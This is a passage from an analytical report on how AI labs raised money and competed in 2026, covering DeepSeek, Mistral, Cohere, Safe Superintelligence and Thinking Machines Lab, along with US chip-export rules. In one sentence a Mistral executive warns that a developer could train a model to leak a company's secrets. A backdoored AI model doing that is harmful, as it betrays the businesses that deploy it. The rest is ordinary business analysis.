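| Share from state-backed investors | 2% | 27% |
| Largest known investors | Liang Wenfeng (about 20 billion yuan) | Tencent; battery maker CATL and its chairman (10 billion yuan each) |

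The first round valued DeepSeek at about $59 billion and left Liang firmly in charge. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Liang supplied two-fifths of the money himself, and few founders could do that or get the terms he did. Almost all the other investors had to put their money into entities that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed sooner.

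The second round brought in China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and other state-backed companies, according to details obtained by The Information (*Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*). The state-owned chipmaker SMIC and the memory chipmaker CXMT also joined. Their investment could become a form of supplier financing if DeepSeek uses more Chinese chips.

DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round while it was still raising the money, partly because chips were getting so expensive. Over the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. DeepSeek raised more in one round than xAI did in its first two years, but at 19 million yuan a server, the whole $15.8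 billion would buy only about 44,000 chips, enough to fill about a ninth of a one-gigawatt site.

DeepSeek was also saving in case the AI boom ended. It had seen the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, fall sharply, partly because early investors sold as soon as they were allowed to. Zhipu had raised about $560 million in its listing and MiniMax about $620 million. At the spending rates in their filings, these sums would have paid for about two and a half years of research computing at Zhipu and over four at MiniMax. But neither company can stay near the frontier at those rates, because the leading labs' computing bills have been growing three- to fourfold a year.

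After listing, a company can also sell more shares whenever its price is high. In June 2026 the market valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. At that valuation, Zhipu could have raised more by selling a 1% stake than it had raised in the whole listing.

### Chip controls as a limit on quantity

US controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, whereas a tax would only make computing more expensive. When the supply is nearly fixed, spending more mostly raises the price, as DeepSeek found.

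Chinese companies could not import restricted chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. According to an index cited by The Business Times, renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that rate, the price of buying one in China, about $355,000, would pay for more than five and a half years of rental abroad.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted this route. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries.

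Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, little more than a third of the cluster that trained V3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

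Moonshot, which rents its computing power, expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, The Business Times reports. If each new model still came out two months behind the frontier, Moonshot's best model would be five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with one a year. With yearly releases, each model would probably also start further behind. Moonshot has a reason to make the rule sound damaging, though the release estimate comes from unnamed people and not from a public appeal. The government may grant some licences, and it is taking comments on the rule until January 2027.

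Chinese chips could eventually ease the limit on computing power. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that they worked well for running models but struggled with training them, which is much harder. But by the end of that month, Meituan had trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its next flagship, V5, in 2027. DeepSeek may still change this plan, which *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) attributes to industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper.

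### The latest models

| Company | Newest models in early December 2026 | Next flagship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (August), V4.1-Flash (September, updated in October) | V5, reportedly training in 2027 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | date depends on overseas computing |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 (November) | GLM-5.5, possibly 2027 |
| MiniMax | M4 (December) | – |

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests why the company has fallen further behind the frontier since R1. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 sixteen months earlier. Over the same period, the compute used in frontier training runs would have grown more than eightfold on Epoch AI's trend. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier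 on reasoning, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall.

Much of V4's design is aimed at making long tasks more efficient. The model merges the stored entries for neighbouring tokens, then either uses only the most relevant ones or compresses them so heavily that using them all is practical. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory that V3.2 needed and 27% of the arithmetic per new token. These savings let a limited supply of chips handle more customer requests.

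V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, about a third as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek says the model beat Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on several tests of programming, hacking and office work, and beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek chose the tests and compared the model with rivals released before Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said in online posts that the October update gives shorter answers and finishes tasks faster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

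Zhipu has had to build GLM-5.4 by improving an existing model with 750 billion weights, while the delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. It had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

These companies have published most of their model weights, which other developers build on, but DeepSeek may not always publish its own. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy that compares each new model with existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the best open one, but a model that matches it needs extra safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will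 keep the weights private unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety. Other newcomers can therefore rely less on DeepSeek's free models as it gets closer to the frontier.

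## How far has Mistral got, and who pays for it?

Mistral makes the best AI model developed outside the United States and China, but it has never come within six months of the frontier. By September 2026 it had raised about €6.5 billion, a good part of it from large companies that also buy its products. Many of its customers want a supplier that a foreign government can't order to cut them off.

### The money

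Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Two months later, before it had a product, the company raised €105 million.

| Date | New money | Main backer | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed | about €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | about $2 billion |
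| June 2024 | €600 million, including €132 million in debt | General Catalyst | about €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | €11.7 billion |
| March 2026 | €722 million loan | a group of banks | – |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics | over €21 billion |

Mistral has raised about $7.5 billion in total, at the exchange rate used for the March loan. That is less than a fifth of what xAI raised while it was a separate company. Mistral's September valuation of about $24 billion was less than half of Moonshot's valuation a month later.

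The first investors were betting on the founders, who soon produced models that did well for their size. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model released in September 2023, beat a Meta model with nearly twice as many weights on every benchmark Mistral tried. Mixtral 8x7B followed in December. It used about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token and matched or beat Meta's 70-billion-weight model on most tests, though neither Mistral model was close to GPT-4.

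In February 2024 Mistral released a closed model, Mistral Large, and Microsoft agreed to sell it through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft also invested €15 million in Mistral. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the agreement didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Three weeks after signing with Mistral, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, but Mistral kept its founders and went on raising money.

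ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's 2025 round for about 11% of the shares. It is also a Mistral customer. Nvidia took part in the September 2026 round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, so some of Mistral's funding also comes from a supplier. Samsung makes memory for AI chips, but Mistral buys the finished chips from Nvidia.

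### Large 4

Mistral previewed its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, described the cluster as a 10-megawatt facility in France (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). That is consistent with the number of chips, since chips of this kind need about 2.5 kilowatts each.

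Training Mistral Large 4 took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% of that speed, 3,800 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two months, as much as was used to train GPT-4 and about a twenty-fifth of what was used to train Grok 4.

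The run was cheap compared with a frontier run in 2026, which costs somewhere between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Mistral's March loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, two months of training would cost roughly $13 million, including electricity, by the method Cottier and colleagues use for companies that own their hardware. Like DeepSeek's famous figure, this leaves out experiments and staff. Renting similar chips at the late November price of $7.19 an hour would have cost about $39 million.

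Large 4 was well behind the best models of the same month. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, and *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives Large 4's score on a minor revision of that version.

| Model | Score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | no |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 57 | no |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 46 | from 4 November |
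| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | no |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) and GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 32 | yes |
| Large 4 (Mistral) | 26 | yes |

Large 4 did better at programming. Mistral reports 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, against 40% for GLM-5.3, and says this put Large 4 first among open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis had already measured at 67%, took that place when Moonshot released its weights six days after Mistral released Large 4's.

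Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index puts it at 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57%. Mistral does report the highest score of any model, 82%, on one part of the index, which tests whether a model can reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. But Maier points out that several leading closed models score near zero on that part because they refuse the task, so the scores partly depend on whether a model will attempt it.

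A shortage of computing power explains much of why Mistral lags behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it explains less well why Mistral lags behind DeepSeek. By the estimate above, training Large 4 took about twice as much compute as pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which uses the same number of weights per token. DeepSeek may have run more experiments beforehand, or learned more from other companies' models.

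### The three tests

Mistral attempted entry. It had raised over $1 billion by June 2024, and Large 4 probably passes the compute test as well.

Mistral has not reached the frontier. It ranked its own Mistral Large second to GPT-4, which was then eleven months old, and Medium 3 was eight months behind the frontier in May 2025. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the Large 4 preview scored 38 on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from four Chinese companies, including Moonshot. The Moonshot model was presumably Kimi K3, which provides a rough comparison for Large 4. Another model had first reached K3's level on 5 March by Epoch AI's index and on about 23 April by the index Raschka used.

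A model below that level on 6 October was therefore at least seven months behind on the first index and at least five and a half months behind on the second. Mistral then trained Large 4 for three more weeks. Even if that brought it level with K3, it was more than six months behind on both indexes by 29 October. It could pass only by being clearly better than K3 overall. Its programming scores suggest that this is possible, but its general score does not.

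Since it hasn't reached the frontier, Mistral can't pass the test for staying there.

### What customers buy

Anyone can download Large 4 and use it for their own business without paying. According to Maier, a company offering the model to others as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. So Mistral can still charge cloud companies that resell the model. It also sells access to models on its own servers, installs them on customers' machines and adapts them to customers' data with a product called Forge. For example, a bank can keep its records on its own computers and pay for a smaller model trained to do one job well.

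Mistral says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Mensch said in February 2026 that annualized revenue was over $400 million, up from about $20 million twelve months before, and that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion in 2026. By comparison, Anthropic took in about $400 million in revenue every three days in the second quarter.

Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care mostly ask for continuity because they worry about losing access to closed models. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. It disabled them for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or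 any remedy in their contracts. They think most countries can realistically control where models run, what happens to their data and how they govern its use, but that training models at the leaders' pace is beyond nearly all of them.

Mistral's offer fits that advice, but the June order doesn't explain its high valuation. On the day the US issued the order, Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a €20 billion valuation. It raised that amount in September at only a slightly higher valuation, so investors had already decided before the order that European demand was worth paying for.

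The independence Mistral sells is also incomplete, because its chips come from Nvidia and the US government could restrict the supply. The government couldn't, however, take back a model that a customer had already downloaded.

### Selling computing power before building it

*Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the March loan of $830 million pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips. The chips are for a 44-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion site in Sweden, due to open in 2027.

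In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use some of Mistral's European chips in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Microsoft, which started as a distributor of Mistral's models, thus became a tenant in its data centres, as Anthropic is in SpaceX's. Unlike SpaceX, Mistral is finding tenants while it builds its data centres.

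*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping line CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts bought computing power from Mistral for several years ahead. Mistral hopes to have up to a gigawatt of computing capacity in Europe by 2030. These advance sales can help a company borrow, just as Anthropic's promise to lease Google chips persuaded lenders to pay for them.

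A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, five times the total Mistral has raised. The Bruyères-le-Châtel site is less than a twentieth of that size. Most of the gigawatt therefore depends on money Mistral doesn't have yet. The capacity it sells to tenants won't be available for training.

### What governments have supplied

European public bodies have helped Mistral in several ways:

- **Machine time.** Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU helped to fund, when it released Mistral 7B in 2023. It trained Large 4 on its own chips.
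- **Shares.** Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, and Luxembourg took part in the September 2026 round. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's, was one of its co-leaders.
- **Debt.** Bpifrance was also among the lenders in March.
- **Purchases.** France's armed forces signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models, announced in January 2026, and Caisse des Dépôts joined the advance sale of computing power.

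The total is hard to estimate because Mistral names the September investors without saying how much each paid. Private investors clearly supplied most of the money in the earlier rounds, and ASML alone provided nearly half of the €2.8 billion raised up to September 2025. Mistral would like more help. In *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*, Chang (2026) reports the company's argument that American companies could otherwise buy cheap French electricity and sell it back to Europe as expensive AI services.

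### Cohere

Cohere chose a similar position earlier. Aidan Gomez, one of the inventors of the transformer, founded it in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. The company sells to businesses and governments that want to run models on their own systems. It designed Command A, its main model of 2025, to run on two chips, which a customer can fit in an ordinary server room.

By September 2025 Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion and investors valued it at about $7 billion. It was privately owned, and its shareholders included Nvidia and AMD. By the end of 2025 its revenue was running at about $240 million a year. Canada's support for Cohere is easier to count than Europe's support for Mistral. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power from a new data centre in Canada. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, agreed in April 2026,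 gives it a base in Germany and could make Aleph Alpha's backers part-owners of the combined company.

### Entry at the frontier, or a place behind it?

Mensch said in October that Mistral would catch up with the American leaders within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Three weeks of further training did raise Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, and Mistral now has money for larger runs. But if all 13,800 chips it bought with the March loan ran for two months, they would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Mistral would need much better methods than its rivals to catch up that quickly, and so far it trails Chinese companies that used less compute.

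There is a stronger case that Mistral can build a viable business behind the frontier. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* says Mistral is clearly outdistanced as a model developer but may have found its own market. Revenue growth and advance sales support that view. So does Mistral's decision to include Chinese models in its offer, which ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) reported in August, because a company can make money selling computing power and support for its rivals' models without having the best model itself.

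That decision also shows where Mistral is vulnerable. Another European cloud company could host the same Chinese models, which are free to download and score higher than Large 4. Stock has questioned whether businesses can trust them, since a developer could train a model to leak a company's secrets. Unless customers share that worry, Mistral has to compete on price and service. Nolan reports that the preview of Large 4 cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Aleph Alpha had also offered a European alternative and found too few buyers for its model.

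Staying the same distance behind will also get more expensive. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a company that spent $13 million on a run in 2026 will need about $560 million for the equivalent run in 2029. That is more than Mistral was earning per year in February, when Mensch gave his figure.

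## What have the labs founded by departing researchers raised and built?

Seven labs founded since 2024 by well-known AI researchers have raised at least $15 billion, and none is known to have released a model within six months of the frontier. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion of that, slightly more than Mistral, without releasing anything. Thinking Machines Lab has released four language models, all well behind the leading models. Much of the recent money comes from Nvidia, which also makes the chips both companies plan to use.

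Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls such companies "neolabs" and also counts Sakana AI, Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Adaption Labs among them. Typically, a famous researcher leaves Google, OpenAI or Meta, recruits former colleagues and raises a very large sum, often over a billion dollars, before there is a product. The lab then rents chips or gets a supplier to promise it some.

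### Why investors pay before there is a product

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the precedent for these labs. It earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, mentions trillion-dollar valuations at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who thinks a new lab has even a small chance of similar success can justify paying a high price for a stake in it.

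Suppose an investor buys shares in a lab valued at $32 billion. If the lab succeeds, it will be worth $1 trillion, but selling more shares along the way will halve the investor's stake, so the investor will get back about 16 times the investment. If failure returns nothing, the investor breaks even on average when the chance of success is 6.4%.

If the investor could expect to get half the money back from a buyer after a failure, the chance of success needed would fall to 3.3%. That money could come from a licence-and-hire deal like Inflection's or from an ordinary purchase, in which venture investors usually get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. A lab valued at $32 billion that has raised $3 billion could therefore sell for $3 billion and still repay its investors in full.

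The floor matters less to an investor who wants a higher return, whose decision depends almost entirely on how likely the large payoff is. To triple the money on average, as compensation for the risk and a wait of many years, that investor needs a 19% chance of success without the floor and about 17% with it.

Investors can learn more by waiting for a product, but they may have to pay more. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months while it released nothing, so an investor who waited would have paid over six times as much for the same stake and still had no product to evaluate.

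### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI has about 50 employees and offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). They planned only one product, a safe superintelligence, which is an AI far more capable than people.

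| Date | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion, from Nvidia | undisclosed |

The April 2025 round was larger than expected. In February, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) had reported that Sutskever was raising more than $1 billion.

Safe Superintelligence's total funding is uncertain. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* adds up these three rounds to get $8 billion and warns that other published totals contradict each other. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), published on the day of Nvidia's announcement, gives more than $7 billion, citing the data company PitchBook. If that figure leaves out Nvidia's money, the total is over $12 billion.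 But the known rounds before July 2026 add up to only $3 billion, so $8 billion is the safer estimate.

Nvidia and SSI didn't disclose the size of the investment either. Bloomberg described it as several billion dollars, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion.

In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, which turned it down. Gross then left for Meta's own superintelligence laboratory, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. SSI thus had a possible buyer, but its investors couldn't count on a sale, because the founders could refuse one and Meta could hire a founder without buying the investors' shares.

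As SSI has raised more, a sale priced on its staff would also recover a smaller share of its investors' money. Google's deal with Character.AI cost about $85 million for each person it hired. At that price, SSI's 50 or so employees would be worth a little over $4 billion, which would have covered the $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 but only about half of the $8 billion it has now raised. The comparison is rough because Google was paying largely for one famous researcher, as a buyer of SSI presumably would be.

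SSI said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI will get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which had reached full production. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up".

If the leaders' total computing power grows fivefold a year, as the compute in frontier training runs has, SSI's tenfold increase would only halve the ratio of their computing power to its own. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, roughly what xAI had at the end of 2024.

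xAI had also used about $8 billion when it released Grok 3 in February 2025. SSI now has a similar sum, but on Epoch AI's trend a frontier training run in early 2027 will cost about twelve times as much as one did then. SSI is unlikely to reach the frontier by copying xAI, so its investors must be betting that Sutskever has found a better method.

Very little evidence about that method is public. By 14 November 2026, 29 months after it was founded, SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch. Nvidia saw some of the research before investing and said SSI had reached significant milestones. Nvidia's statement is better evidence than SSI's own word because Nvidia risked billions of dollars on SSI, though it also stood to gain a customer.

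In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said SSI was about to launch its first model. Globes reported a rumour that the model could learn continuously, changing its weights as it read. An ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training, and a document that a user gives it affects only the current conversation. Globes attributed the rumour to unnamed experts, and the launch it expected within days never happened, so the rumour deserves little credence.

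Globes also wrote that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. He has softened his position somewhat, saying that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. Still, FutureSearch put the chance of any public model, product or research demonstration before the end of 2026 at 5%. It had earlier put the chance of complete silence through 2028 at 42%.

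SSI therefore cannot count as having reached the frontier, because that test requires a released model. It may have an excellent model internally, but until SSI releases it, customers have no additional choice and the incumbents' hold on the market is not reduced.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors. The encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* lists OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and two former OpenAI vice-presidents, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng, among the founding team. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first outside funding, which is normally a few million dollars. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Albania, where Murati was born,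 invested $10 million.

The investors had backed a team, and some of its members soon left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Unlike a company that makes a licence-and-hire deal, an employer that hires people one at a time owes their old lab's investors nothing.

Nvidia invested despite the departures. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" and that the two companies would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. A typical site of that size costs about $38 billion, 19 times what Thinking Machines had raised in its seed round, so other companies or lenders will have to pay for most of it.

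By September the company was looking for more money. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. It later increased that figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in the lab, which gave it an interest in a high valuation, and the sale was still under negotiation. Six billion dollars would rent a gigawatt site for only about eight months.

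### The Inkling models

In October 2025 Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, a service for adapting models to a customer's needs. The customer supplies the data and the training program, and Thinking Machines runs the program on its chips. At first Tinker worked only with other developers' open-weight models. In May 2026 the company previewed a model that could respond in conversation without waiting for its turn, as SiliconANGLE reported. Inkling, the company's first full language model, followed in July.

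| Model | Released in 2026 | Total weights | Weights used per token | Score on old index | Score on new index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 | 12 |
| Inkling Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | – | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26 billion | 3.1 billion | – | 20 |

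The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests with harder ones in October, so the two columns can't be compared. Inkling's score fell from 41 to 12 because of this change.

Inkling was the best American open-weight model when it came out, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but behind the best Chinese models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It was also unreliable on facts, answering 40% of the knowledge questions correctly and giving wrong answers to 63% of the rest instead of declining to answer.

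Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, notes that Thinking Machines trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. With 41 billion active parameters, training took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by the same rule of thumb used for DeepSeek's V3. This is just over the cut-off for an attempt at entry, but about half of what GPT-4 took in 2023. Renting H100s for the run at $2 an hour each would have cost about $15 million, less than 1% of the seed round. Like the figures for DeepSeek and Mistral, this excludes experiments and staff.

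In the last phase of training, Thinking Machines also used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). So an American lab with $2 billion was also distilling a Chinese rival's model, although Moonshot had chosen to give that model away.

Inkling 2 Small is much better. It scores 31 on the new index with fewer than half as many weights in use, while Mistral's Large 4 scores 26. A company less than two years old has thus overtaken Europe's best-known developer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning, which included hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. On many of these, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code worked.

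The new model is still far behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, twice as high, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher still.

In Thinking Machines' own six tests of programming and research skill, Inkling 2 Small beat Kimi K3 on three and lost on three. If the two models are about equally good, Inkling 2 Small was roughly six and a half to eight months behind on 5 November, because another model first reached K3's level in March or April 2026. It would therefore have just missed the six-month cut-off. Programming is probably one of its strengths, so its overall lag may be longer.

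The gap is smaller on some narrow technical work. In a test that gave models ten hours to make 69 pieces of chip software run faster, Inkling 2 Small succeeded on 54 on average, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Large 4.

Axios reported in July that Thinking Machines was concentrating on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. This strategy is similar to Mistral's and exposes the company to the same competition. Its Inkling 2 Mini model is small enough to run on a laptop, and it uses 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token to get more computation out of the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it matched Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at a sixth of the cost per task, $0.59 against $3.53. But OpenAI's small model, GPT-6 Luna, scored eight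 points higher at $0.15 per task. A customer would need a reason other than price or quality to choose Inkling over Luna, such as keeping data on its own machines or changing the model's weights.

### Labs with other methods

| Lab | Main founders came from | Money raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | about $2.1 billion (October 2025) | open-weight models at the frontier |
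| AMI Labs | Meta | $1.03 billion (March 2026) | world models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion (April 2026) | AI that learns from its own experience |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million (September 2025) | AI scientists that run physical experiments |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion (December 2026) | AI for machine learning, science and engineering |

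Reflection AI is the only one of these five that set out to match the leading general models. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded it in 2024 to automate programming, then turned to building an American open-weight alternative to DeepSeek. Nvidia led its $2 billion funding round in October 2025.

At AMI Labs, Yann LeCun is developing an alternative to language models, which he thinks are the wrong starting point. A language model learns by predicting the next token. LeCun's method hides part of a video or image and trains the model to predict a summary of the missing part instead of every detail. A model trained this way should be able to predict that a falling glass will break without predicting the position of each splinter. LeCun thinks machines could learn to plan in the physical world this way. It is unclear whether the method can also produce models that write, program and do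 the other work that earns Anthropic and OpenAI their revenue.

David Silver's approach at Ineffable Intelligence has a stronger record. At DeepMind he led the work on AlphaZero, which used reinforcement learning to master chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat the best existing programs. Silver wants a system that discovers knowledge for itself, whereas DeepSeek and other developers apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on human text. Games suit his approach because they can be played millions of times and have a clear result, but most work is slower and harder to score.

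Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round was the largest ever in Europe and valued the company at $5 billion. In September 2026 it added six people it calls co-founders, four of them from DeepMind. Kahn notes that three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II.

Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, uses physical experiments to score its AI's proposals. The AI proposes a new material, robots make and test it, and the result becomes training data. No other lab has these data, but each experiment takes far longer than checking a sum. The company raised $300 million in its first round, too little to count as an attempt at a frontier model.

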